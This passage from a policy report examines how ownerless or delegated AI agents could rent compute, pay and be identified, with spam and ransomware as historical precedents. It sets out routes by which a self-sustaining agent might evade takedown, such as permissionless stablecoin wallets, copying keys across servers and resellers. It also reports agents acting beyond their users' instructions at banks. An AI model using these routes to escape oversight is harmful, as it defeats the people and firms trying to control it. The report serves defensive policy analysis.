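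So if a closed model became able to support itself as an ownerless agent, its maker's safeguards might contain the danger for about three to seven months, after which an equally able model would probably be free to download. This estimate is rough because none of these indexes measures a model's ability to earn enough to pay for its servers and avoid takedowns. But it suggests that refusing service would give hosts and payment companies time to prepare, though it wouldn't work for long as the only barrier. The change could also be sudden, because a company publishes weights on a single day and can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

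### Who will rent out a computer

An open model still has to run somewhere, and people disagree about how much of a barrier this is. One view is that computing power is easy to police, because large cloud companies have sign-up checks like AWS's and can suspend customers. Qu and colleagues reject this view. They argue that central control would make such agents less common but not prevent them ("centralized control affects prevalence, not existence"), because an agent could spread itself over several providers and countries and pay some of them in cryptocurrency.

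Allen and colleagues describe another source: decentralised networks where people rent out their own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. These networks can be substantially cheaper than a conventional cloud. They are best suited to smaller jobs, such as running a trained model, because their machines communicate over the public internet, which is too slow for large jobs to run well. The survey leaves open how anyone could detect and shut down an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

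The two sides seem to have partly different amounts of computing power in mind. An agent that pays a provider for access to a model needs only a small, ordinary server. As *Personality Self-Replicators* points out, it looks like any other web application that uses a language model, so a host may have no reason to notice it. An agent that runs a large model itself needs enough specialised hardware to hold about a terabyte of weights. Far fewer suppliers can provide that, the bill is much larger, and an unknown customer is more likely to attract questions. Policing server rentals could therefore work fairly well against agents that run their own large models. Model providers and payment companies are better placed to act against agents that use a provider's model.

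The threat depends heavily on how much computing power can be rented without checks, which neither Qu and colleagues nor *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates. An ownerless agent could exist with only a few willing hosts, but a population of thousands would need more, unless those hosts were large or very careless.

Qu and colleagues reply that even rare agents could matter, just as early malware and botnets looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. The comparison partly weakens their argument, because a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control, does most of its damage by being large. If central control can keep ownerless agents rare, it probably prevents much of the harm.

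Proposed defenses include watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental and making fully automated sign-ups more expensive or awkward. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosts look for servers that call language models very often and check them for signs of danger. Both ideas were easier to apply when few honest customers automated their server rentals or called language models so often. Companies such as Cloudflare now invite agents to deploy software without an account, so a program that rents a server and calls a language model every few seconds may well be doing what its owner asked.

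## Historical cases: payments as the limit on spam and ransomware

Criminals automated parts of their work long before AI agents existed, and they too needed ways to get paid. Two well-documented cases, spam and ransomware, give some idea of how much this need limited them. Spammers depended on banks that could cut them off. Ransomware is malicious software used to lock a victim's files, or threaten to leak them, until the victim pays. Its makers had few convenient ways to collect large sums until cryptocurrency appeared.

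### Following the money from spam

On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum sent out an email advertising Viagra. The email linked to a shop that ran on a computer in Brazil and had a domain from a Russian registrar. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. A package arrived from India ten days after a purchase.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this chain and many others to find which link would be hardest for spammers to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and visited the sites with automated browsers. They focused on shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, and matched them to 45 affiliate programs. An affiliate program runs the shop, takes the payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission.

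The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer told them which bank processed each payment for the seller. The banks authorised 76 of these purchases and completed 56. Three of the 13 banks involved handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam. That figure assumes that all shops in the same program used the same bank, which repeat purchases almost always confirmed.

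Other links in the chain were concentrated too, with a single registrar, NauNet, supplying almost 40% of the domains. But a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and criminals sold access to hijacked computers in Asia for about a cent each. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, took days or weeks to open, and Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open one in under five days. Over another four months of purchases, they saw many programs switch banks, but only one new bank joined the list.

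The banks were a promising target because they were few and hard to replace. In 2011 this was only a prediction, and evidence of what happened when banks closed the accounts came from another study.

### When the accounts closed

Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers in June 2011, and brand owners began filing complaints in large numbers that November. A brand owner would buy a fake from a seller, and the card network would use the purchase to identify the seller's bank. The bank then had to act or risk a fine.

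In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed the effects on 40 programs selling medicines or counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders over about two years, 429 of them successfully, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. Almost every account that drew a complaint went out of use within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from the same program, both for accounts that drew a complaint and for accounts that went out of use without a known one.

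| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Overall, 21% of the accounts with complaints led to no further sale, only slightly more than the 18% of other accounts. Complaints had a clearer effect in forcing sellers to change banks. This was expensive because banks commonly hold back about 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller that lost its account could also lose this money, in many cases more than $1 million.

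The sellers of counterfeit software suffered much more than the medicine sellers. The numbers are small, but other evidence supports this. One software company had complained about every program and then about each new account the programs opened, so banks had little reason to accept them as customers. A participant on a Russian-speaking forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and most of those sellers found another bank.

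Sellers adapted, but their workarounds usually had drawbacks. Some phoned new customers or demanded photo ID to screen out undercover buyers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Others disguised what they sold. In 2010, close to 90% of medicine purchases carried the correct code for that type of shop, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Because only a brand's owner could complain about fakes of it, two other sellers dropped the complaining company's products and kept selling other brands.

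McCoy and colleagues measured whether shops could take cards, not how much spam people received, and a spammer whose program closed could advertise for another. Their study is still unusually good evidence for a payment barrier because it includes dated interventions and a comparison group.

Some of the software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the success of such alternatives depends on how familiar customers are with them and how motivated those customers are. Someone looking for cheap software can easily go elsewhere if a shop won't take a card, but a company that has lost its files to ransomware may be willing to spend a day learning how to buy bitcoin.

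### A ransom by post

In December 1989 someone mailed floppy disks from London to computer users around the world. Scotland Yard counted at least 10,000 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus*. The disks offered a questionnaire about the risk of AIDS, but they also secretly installed a program. After the computer had restarted about 90 times, the program hid the user's files, scrambled their names and demanded $189 or $378 for a "software lease", payable to a post office box in Panama.

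The economics were poor. *Warning*, a post on the academic mailing list Humanist, put the cost of each disk at more than $3 including postage. At that rate, 10,000 disks cost over $30,000, and the sender needed about 160 people to pay the lower price to break even.

The encryption was poor too. The program changed only the names of files, not their contents (Virus Bulletin, January 1990). Jim Bates, who analysed the disk, soon wrote a free recovery tool for victims. Police arrested a suspect, the American zoologist Joseph Popp, on 1 February 1990, less than eight weeks after the first disks went out. Popp said he had never made a penny from the project (Virus Bulletin, March 1990). The scheme had several weaknesses, so a better way to pay would not have made it succeed.

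### Better encryption, then better payments

Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, solved the encryption problem. If a malicious program contains the key that unlocks the files, an expert can extract it, as happened with the AIDS disk. Their solution was public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. It works like this:

1. The attacker puts the locking key in the program and keeps the unlocking key.
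2. On each victim's computer, the program makes a new random key and encrypts the files with it.
3. It encrypts that random key with the attacker's locking key, then erases the original.
4. The victim sends the encrypted random key to the attacker along with the ransom.
5. The attacker decrypts it and sends it back, and the victim recovers the files.

A victim who pays can't help other victims, because every computer has a different random key. Young and Yung built a working version for the Macintosh that took up less than 7 kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds.

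Their plan for collecting the money was much less developed. The victim would phone the attacker, who would ask for a "suitable ransom". They discussed electronic money mainly as something to seize. For example, a virus might encrypt the electronic cash on a victim's computer and hold it until the victim handed over half. Young and Yung's 2017 retrospective, *Cryptovirology*, presents this as what criminals now do with bitcoin. It also recalls critics who insisted that no victim would pay.

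CryptoLocker, which began to spread in September 2013, combined this kind of encryption with payment in bitcoin. The lack of a suitable payment method probably explains part of the 17-year gap, but bitcoin had existed since 2009, and CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid cash vouchers. There were also far fewer people to attack in the mid-1990s. Young and Yung point out that home computers were mostly offline then and many people had never heard of the internet.

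### What victims have paid

The two main sets of figures for later payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. According to the security training organisation SANS, Chainalysis gathers the addresses of attackers' wallets from ransom notes, dark-web posts and firms that help victims. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) uses reports that financial firms must file with the agency. The Chainalysis totals below come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* for 2021 to 2023 and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* for 2024 and 2025.

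| Year | Chainalysis | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $983 million | |
| 2022 | $567 million | |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | |

These numbers are approximate. Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more wallets, and it expects its 2025 total to reach about $900 million, which would turn an 8% fall into a slight rise. FinCEN includes attempted payments, and it gives two totals for 2013 to 2021, $2.4 billion and $1.56 billion. By either total, victims paid far more in 2023 than in an average year from 2013 to 2021.

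Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the payments in FinCEN's data. Attackers overwhelmingly received the money in wallets that no company controls, then used cryptocurrency exchanges to launder it. An exchange is therefore one of the few places where a company can check who is cashing out or refuse to serve them.

The US Treasury has tried to limit ransomware payments by sanctioning cryptocurrency exchanges. It first did so in September 2021, when it accused SUEX of handling ransomware proceeds, and it sanctioned Garantex, a larger exchange, in April 2022. Ransomware payments fell sharply in 2022. The sanctions may have helped, but the war in Ukraine had also disrupted some gangs. Payments then rose to a record in 2023, so the sanctions weren't enough to keep them down.

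Ransomware payments fell by a third in 2024, while the number of reported incidents fell by only 2%. FinCEN links the fall in payments to police action against two gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, which together had taken about $650 million over three years.

Victims have also become less willing to pay. Chainalysis puts the share who paid in 2025 at 28%, down from 78.9% in 2022 (Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*). The real fall may be smaller, since gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 and have reason to exaggerate.

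Lower payments don't necessarily mean less harm. The casino company MGM refused to pay its attackers but still estimated its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. *The State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by the security company Sophos of 2,158 IT and security staff at organisations that had been attacked, found that the median payment had fallen but the average recovery cost had risen.

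### How much of this was due to payments

Bitcoin probably mattered most for large ransoms. The median payment in FinCEN's data for 2024 was $155,257. A victim paying that with prepaid vouchers worth, say, $500 each would need more than 300. A bank transfer could cover the full amount, but the bank might block it or ask who was receiving it. Anonymous gangs probably could not collect a billion dollars a year from companies in other countries without something like cryptocurrency.

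But the 97% share shows only that attackers prefer bitcoin. Some would switch if it disappeared, perhaps to Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be harder to trace, which already appears in 2% of reports. There is also no comparison group like the one in the spam study, since bitcoin became available almost everywhere at once.

Attackers also learned to use encryption that victims couldn't break. They could buy access to a company's network instead of breaking in themselves, and in 2025 sellers asked an average of about $671 for it, according to SANS. Skilled programmers began selling ready-made ransomware to other criminals. Insurance could have raised payments by giving victims the means to pay, or lowered them where insurers insisted on good backups. It isn't possible to tell from the payment totals how much each of these causes contributed.

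The swings since 2021 are especially hard to attribute to payment technology, because attackers used bitcoin throughout while the annual total roughly halved and doubled again within two years. Bitcoin seems close to necessary for ransomware on its present scale, but it doesn't explain when ransomware grows or shrinks, and no one can credibly estimate what percentage it contributes. There is stronger evidence that closing accounts hurts sellers of fakes.

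### What carries over to AI agents

The spam studies are most useful for comparing how quickly defenders can remove something an attacker depends on with how quickly the attacker can replace it. An undercover purchase cost a few tens of dollars and could get a seller's merchant account shut within weeks, while the seller needed weeks and sometimes a great deal of money to replace it. An agent that depends on a merchant account would face the same problem, because it can't speed up the bank's checks, however fast it fills in forms. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can make another in moments, so closing wallets one at a time would achieve little.

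The software campaign also suggests that barriers work better when they cover every provider and defenders keep following up. Holding back money as a deposit might also help, since an agent that broke the rules would lose money even if it soon found another provider.

Ransomware shows that a threat can stay small for years and then grow when a suitable payment system appears. For years after 1996, anyone counting attacks could have concluded that the threat was mostly theoretical. The payment system that later helped it grow was built for other purposes. Companies are now building payment systems to let agents shop, and these could also help people or agents do harm that the systems were not built for.

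The comparison fits best when people misuse agents to make money, because they have to collect it from victims or customers, as spammers and ransomware gangs do. It hardly applies to harms that require no payment, such as a delegated agent's mistakes or an attack by someone who doesn't care about profit.

Ransomware gangs usually want to spend their money in the ordinary economy, so many of them eventually have to use an exchange, which may check their identity. An ownerless agent that earns cryptocurrency and rents servers from a host that accepts it may never need to cash out, so exchange checks could do much less to stop it than they do to stop the gangs.

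## How agents pay, and what the payment systems check

Agents can pay through two broad kinds of system. Regulated systems, such as card networks, run through banks and other firms that have checked who the customer is and can refuse a payment. Permissionless systems let anyone with the right cryptographic key pay, without checking their legal identity. Companies launched or announced products of both kinds in 2026, and a few products combine them.

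### Paying by card

A card payment normally involves two banks, connected by a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The issuer gives the buyer the card, and the acquirer handles payments for the shop. An agent could type its user's card number into a checkout page, but then anyone who hacked or tricked the agent could use that number almost anywhere. Card companies therefore prefer to give agents a token, a substitute number that is linked to the real card and that they can restrict or cancel separately.

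ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, works this way. It is open to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who are 18 or older, and it pays for purchases by "dots", OpenAI's agents for carrying out a user's tasks. Suppose a user who has already added a card asks for a new kettle. The purchase then goes through these steps, which Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, sets out:

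1. The agent chooses a kettle, and the user reviews the item, the total and the card.
2. The user approves the purchase with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check.
3. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date.
4. The agent pays with the token at the shop's ordinary checkout.
5. The shop's fraud software examines the order and may reject it.
6. The charge goes to the real card, and the issuer can decline it like any other.

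The approval in step 2 is the strictest of these checks because a person sees every order. It also records what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026). But it means the agent can't yet spend on its own. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button". OpenAI expects users to eventually replace these approvals with limits on spending, categories of goods or time periods.

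An honest agent can have money and its user's permission and still be unable to buy. Many shops set up their fraud software to keep automated buyers out, and OpenAI warned at the launch that some would block its agents unintentionally. Other sellers block agents on purpose. Constantin reports that United Airlines said on 11 November that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon already stops them from buying on its platform.

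Visa and Mastercard both announced tools for shopping agents in April 2025, and they also have schemes that other companies' agents can use. *The Next AI Frontier*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains how these schemes differ. Visa's Trusted Agent Framework gives an agent credentials that the issuer and acquirer can verify while authorising a payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses tokens that link a particular agent to a customer's account and to the record of what the customer authorised. If the issuer checks that link, a stolen token should be of little use to any other agent.

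In October 2026, the payments processor FIS recommended even tighter limits, giving each agent a virtual card with a spending limit, a list of permitted shops and an automatic expiry date (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). That month, Walmart announced similar controls on the seller's side. Its Agent Profiles, planned for release in November, would let customers cap an agent's spending or require approval before it completes a purchase.

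All these limits work outside the agent, so a cap that the issuer enforces holds even if the agent misreads a budget in its instructions or an attacker persuades it to ignore one. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports an April 2026 note in which the International Monetary Fund observed that an agent may answer the same prompt differently each time, while a payment system must always give the same answer.

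Card payments are also fairly easy to reverse. If a customer reports an unauthorised payment in time, US law generally limits the customer's loss to $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, and the networks' own rules often reduce it to zero. The issuer refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the acquirer, and ultimately the shop, through a chargeback. The shop can contest the chargeback by proving that the customer authorised the payment. That is harder when an agent made the purchase, so lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expect shops to keep blocking agents until they have an accepted form of proof.

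### A mandate for 50 euros of groceries

A mandate is meant to be that proof: a signed, machine-readable record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy or do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses two kinds. An Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, including terms such as a price limit, a preferred shop or whether the purchase must be refundable. A Cart Mandate confirms a specific purchase. Either the user approves the basket, or the agent fills it within the limits of the Intent Mandate.

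Software computes the signature, a string of characters, from the text of the mandate and the signer's secret key. If a dishonest shop changed €50 to €500, the signature would no longer match the text. The mandate doesn't move money, so the payment still travels by card or some other route, and someone on that route has to compare it with the mandate and refuse it if the two disagree.

Suppose a user called Anna signs a mandate on Monday that lets her agent spend up to €50 in total on groceries, at any shop, until Sunday night. On Tuesday the agent spends €38, which leaves €12. The table shows what should happen to some later requests.

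| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €12 of groceries on Friday | Allowed | The total is exactly €50 |
| €20 of groceries on Thursday | Refused | The total would be €58 |
| A €10 phone charger on Thursday | Refused | It isn't groceries |
| €12 of groceries the next Monday | Refused | The mandate has expired |
| €200 of groceries, with the limit edited to €300 | Refused | The signature doesn't match |

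Any shop can check a date or a signature, but the shop that receives Thursday's €20 order can't see that the agent already spent €38 of its €50 limit elsewhere on Tuesday. Only a company that sees all of the agent's payments, such as the card issuer or a wallet provider, can keep the running total. If each shop applied the limit separately, the agent could spend €500 across ten shops.

A limit such as "groceries" is even harder to check, because card networks usually classify the shop and may not see what is in the basket. A €12 gift card from a supermarket might pass as food. Sellers can also lie about what kind of business they are, as some of the medicine sellers that McCoy and colleagues studied did.

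Even a perfectly enforced mandate would allow many bad purchases. Anna's agent could spend all €50 on saffron, or on food she is allergic to. It could pay €50 for a basket that costs €30 at another shop, perhaps because hidden text on the more expensive shop's page steered it there. The agent could also send the food to a stranger, unless the mandate fixes a delivery address.

Wagman gives a larger example, a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent had ordered. Wagman proposes that mandates also record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask first, such as before buying anything nonrefundable. The rule about nonrefundable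 purchases would be easy to enforce, since AP2 can already record whether a purchase must be refundable. Checking whether a hotel is convenient for the beach takes judgement, and the software that does it could make the same mistake as the agent.

The mandate still limits Anna's loss to €50 that week, however badly the agent shops, or to €2,600 in a year if she signs the same mandate every Monday without checking the results. But the limit applies to each user separately, so a criminal who tricked 10,000 such agents into spending €50 each at a fake shop could collect €500,000 before complaints reached the shop's bank.

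### When the agent has the bank password

Mandates and tokens don't protect an account if the agent can reach the money another way, and many people have given agents their bank password. On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that agents the banks had not vetted were reaching accounts at major US banks (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Customers had generally supplied the login details themselves, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the cases Axios described.

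Giving an agent the customer's password is a poor way to delegate. The agent can then do nearly everything the customer can, including moving the whole balance, and the bank can't easily tell which of them is logged in.

Cross lists JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab as firms that stop outside agents from moving customers' money. JPMorgan has blocked some of the services through which customers share their logins (EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026)). Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking dozens of attempts a week, but not yet hundreds, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження* (2026). That is very few for a large brokerage, but the figure includes only the attempts Schwab caught. An agent that works through the customer's own browser may look much like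 the customer.

InternetUA reports that Schwab is preparing to let outside AI models connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other software. The models will be able to look up balances and help with research, but not transfer money. This seems better for customers than a ban, and probably safer too, because people who have a useful, limited way to connect an agent have less reason to give it their password.

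### Paying a cent for a web page

Cards are badly suited to very small purchases. Processors often charge a fixed fee on each payment, which makes it pointless to sell a weather forecast for one cent. Agents may want to buy many things at such low prices, including data, web pages and single uses of another company's software.

A standard called x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed, is meant for these payments. Its name comes from 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered replies that a web server can give, like the familiar 404 for a missing page. The web's designers set it aside decades ago for some future payment system. An agent that wants the one-cent forecast would buy it like this:

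1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currencies it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software compares the price with any limit that its owner has set, then signs a payment of one cent in USDC, a stablecoin.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
5. The seller, or a company acting for it, checks that the signature is valid and the wallet holds enough money, then submits the payment to a blockchain.
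6. Once the payment clears, the server sends the forecast.

In the basic version, nobody checks who the agent is or whom it works for. The seller needs to know only that the payment is good. There is also no chargeback, so if the forecast never arrives, the agent gets its cent back only if the seller chooses to return it. Losing a cent hardly matters, but losing a month's rent on a large server would.

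Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol follows a similar sequence of request, price, payment and delivery, but it can take cards as well as stablecoins. When an agent pays by card, the bank's usual checks apply. So how closely a "payment required" exchange is supervised, and how anonymous it is, depends on the payment method.

Cloudflare is using x402 to build both sides of such a market. Its Monetization Gateway will sit between websites and visiting agents, show each agent a price and let it in once its payment clears. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on 30 September that the gateway was in a closed test with eligible US buyers and sellers, and Cloudflare planned to make it widely available by early 2027.

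Cloudflare Wallets handles the buying side, as Papper describes in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*. A person or firm will hold money in an Account Wallet and create Virtual Wallets for its agents. Each Virtual Wallet can have an allowance, a list of permitted sellers and a maximum size for each payment. A firm might give every employee $100 a week to spend on AI models and have a manager approve anything above that. Papper argues that tight limits let owners give agents more freedom, because an owner can ignore an agent that has only $10 to spend, and the agent can still try many services that cost a few cents each.

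InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that these controls limit single payments but not sequences of payments. An agent stuck in a loop could buy the same data from one seller after another, and each payment would look fine until the allowance ran out.

Search Engine Journal dates the wallets' announcement to 4 August 2026, when customers could only reserve a name for a future wallet. Cloudflare (2026) said on 19 August that a reserved name did not yet let anyone send, receive or hold money.

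### Wallets that need only a key

A Virtual Wallet belongs to an account, so the account's owner can take the money back. But x402 works just as well with a wallet that no company provides. An agent can make one in a fraction of a second, without anyone's permission, by running a program that picks a very large random number as the secret key and computes a public address from it.

The agent pays by signing a transfer with the key. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough. They don't check who signed, what the payment is for, or whether the agent stole the money. If the agent copies the key to another server, it can spend the same money from there, even after someone shuts down the first server.

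The wallet starts empty, so the agent must earn, steal or receive its first funds. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze an address, as Allen and colleagues noted. But they must first learn which address to freeze, and the agent can easily create a new one. A freeze is therefore most useful against a large sum left at one address, and would do little against an agent that spends its earnings on servers within the hour.

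The four ways of paying compare as follows.

| How the agent pays | Who checks the payer's identity | Who can stop a payment | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token | The bank that issued the card | User, network, either bank, seller | The issuer, through a chargeback |
| AP2 mandate | Depends on the payment system underneath | Anyone who compares the payment with the mandate | Depends on the payment system underneath |
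| x402 from a wallet that a company runs | The wallet company, if it asks | Owner, wallet company, seller, stablecoin issuer | Only the seller, by sending a refund |
| x402 from a wallet that needs only a key | Nobody, unless the seller asks | Seller, stablecoin issuer | Only the seller, by sending a refund |

### Which agents these checks restrain

Regulated payment systems can limit a delegated agent very closely. Its owner can cap how much it spends, choose which sellers it can pay, require approval and often get money back, and several different firms can refuse a payment that looks wrong. These controls protect only against harm that involves spending.

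A person who misuses an agent can raise the limits, but these systems make misuse easier to investigate. Someone who ran a scam through ChatGPT Wallet would leave a real card, a verified bank account and a record of every approval. A careful criminal would probably use a stolen card or a wallet that needs only a key instead.

An ownerless agent usually has no card or bank account, so card limits, mandates and chargebacks don't directly constrain it. They restrain it only when it needs something that permissionless money, such as USDC, can't buy. For example, if every company that sells an essential service requires a card, the agent can't buy that service, however much USDC it holds.

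An agent that relies on permissionless money therefore needs at least one suitable seller of each essential item to accept it from strangers. Suppose an agent needs a server, access to a model and a phone number, and that plenty of hosts and model providers accept stablecoins without asking for a name, but every phone company requires a card. The agent could get everything it needs as soon as one phone company accepted anonymous stablecoins, while one more server host would change very little. Permissionless payments could be enough for such an agent while remaining a small part of online commerce, or become common without helping it if no seller of one essential item accepted them.

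### Where the two kinds of money meet

An agent with only permissionless money can still buy from sellers who require a card if someone will exchange one kind of payment for the other. Cryptocurrency exchanges do this openly, and many check identity. A reseller can do it too, for example by buying access to a model with an ordinary business card and selling that access to anyone who pays in USDC. The model company's payment system then records a card from a verified business and nothing about the agent behind the purchase. An agent could also pay a person in cryptocurrency to open an account for it.

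One careless reseller can therefore let customers bypass the checks of every card-only company it buys from. But suppliers can also put pressure on resellers, which have accounts that can be closed and businesses to lose. A supplier that holds resellers responsible for their customers gives them a reason to vet those customers. As with the spammers' banks, this works only if resellers are few or slow to replace.

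Resellers also add to an agent's costs, so an agent that can always use one to get around payment checks may still be unable to cover its expenses. The blogging agent described earlier would have had only about $32 a week left after paying $168 for its model. A reseller that added 20% to that price would charge it about $34 more, which is more than it had left.

If more sellers accepted permissionless payment directly, much of that extra cost would disappear. An agent could also recover from a refusal faster, by moving to another seller that takes the same money, and it could earn money more easily. Papper presents Cloudflare's gateway as a way for sellers to get paid without setting up traditional payment infrastructure. Getting that infrastructure was the hard part for spammers. A program that charges through x402 needs only an address to receive payment, though it still needs something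 to sell and a buyer.

A seller can accept stablecoins and still check who its customers are. A server host, for example, could take USDC and ask for a passport. Papper expects sellers to treat unidentified agents much as websites treat visitors who hide their location, asking for more proof that they can be trusted without assuming they can't be. Agents will be able to choose whether to name the account behind a Cloudflare wallet, and each business will decide whether to favour those that do. The danger from ownerless agents grows most if sellers adopt permissionless payment and also drop their sign-up checks. Sellers have some reason to do both, since much of x402's convenience comes from paying without an account.

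The change could also come quickly, because a company like Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites. If its gateway accepts only buyers with a verified identity, a wide release in 2027 would mostly give delegated agents more places to spend a capped allowance. If it accepts payment from any valid wallet, an agent with only a wallet key could buy from each seller as soon as that seller turns the gateway on.

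## How agents are identified, and who refuses the unidentified

A seller that accepts stablecoins may still want to know who its customer is, and this is harder to establish for an agent than for a person. Suppose an agent asks a hotel's website to cancel a booking for a guest called Maria Lund. The hotel would like to know four things:

1. Which software is acting?
2. Whom is it acting for?
3. What may it do?
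4. Who can withdraw its permission?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, though people often call all of this "identity". The software might be a well-known company's agent working for Lund's ex-husband. It might work for Lund but have permission only to look up her bookings. Or she might have withdrawn her permission yesterday without the hotel finding out.

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. They also propose certification, which provides claims that others can check, such as which tools an agent can use or how closely people supervise it. An agent ID, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, can carry both kinds of information. The framework also includes ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. IDs would help with this too,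 because an agent can split a harmful task among sub-agents on different websites, and IDs could link their activities. Access tokens can't do this because each normally works at only one service, and internet addresses are unreliable because they change and may have many users.

Certification seems the least reliable of these. Nobody can yet give a useful guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, and certifiers can be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

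### Five methods

Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise an agent's operator, the company that runs it. It uses signatures, as payment mandates do:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere or much later.
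3. The hotel's server fetches the published key and checks the signature.
4. The server applies whatever rule the hotel has set for that operator.

The hotel learns which company's agent sent the request, but not whether Lund wanted it. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, so a valid signature from an unknown operator shows only that the request came from the same operator as before.

A company's own programs also need to recognise one another. A standard called SPIFFE gives each running program, or workload, its own name. When an agent starts, a supervising program on the same machine checks facts that the agent can't easily fake, such as which system account it runs under. A server then issues a short-lived certificate with the agent's name on it. The agent shows the certificate to other programs, and the supervisor renews it as long as the checks succeed.

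*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, describes a common but worse alternative. Developers give an agent a permanent key, often because this is the quickest way to get it working, and leave copies in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds a copy can use the key.

Permission is the main concern of OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites already use to let one service act for a user of another. For Lund's booking it would work like this:

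1. The agent sends Lund to the hotel's own sign-in page.
2. She signs in there, so the agent never sees her password.
3. The hotel asks whether the agent may view and cancel bookings, and she agrees.
4. The hotel gives the agent a token that works only for those two tasks.
5. If Lund changes her mind, she cancels the token and keeps her password.

The hotel's records can then show that an agent cancelled the booking on Lund's behalf, which they couldn't if it had used her password. A thief can still use a stolen ordinary token, so NIST recommends an addition called DPoP, which makes the agent prove that it also holds a secret key. Permission gets harder to manage when agents delegate tasks to other agents. Lund's agent might pass the job to a travel company's agent, which needs permission only to cancel that one booking. A specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry permission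 along such a chain and narrow it at each step.

A firm with hundreds of agents also needs a list of them. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID puts agents in the kind of directory firms already use for staff accounts, so administrators can see each agent, limit its access and switch it off. A registry like this can't show whether an agent is still doing what its owner wants. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have warned that a hijacked agent with too much access could approve payments and still look legitimate in the logs.

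World verifies people by scanning their irises, and its AgentKit lets an agent prove that a unique human is behind it. This matters when one person can pose as thousands. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. A website that counted people rather than accounts could give each person one free trial, no matter how many agents they had.

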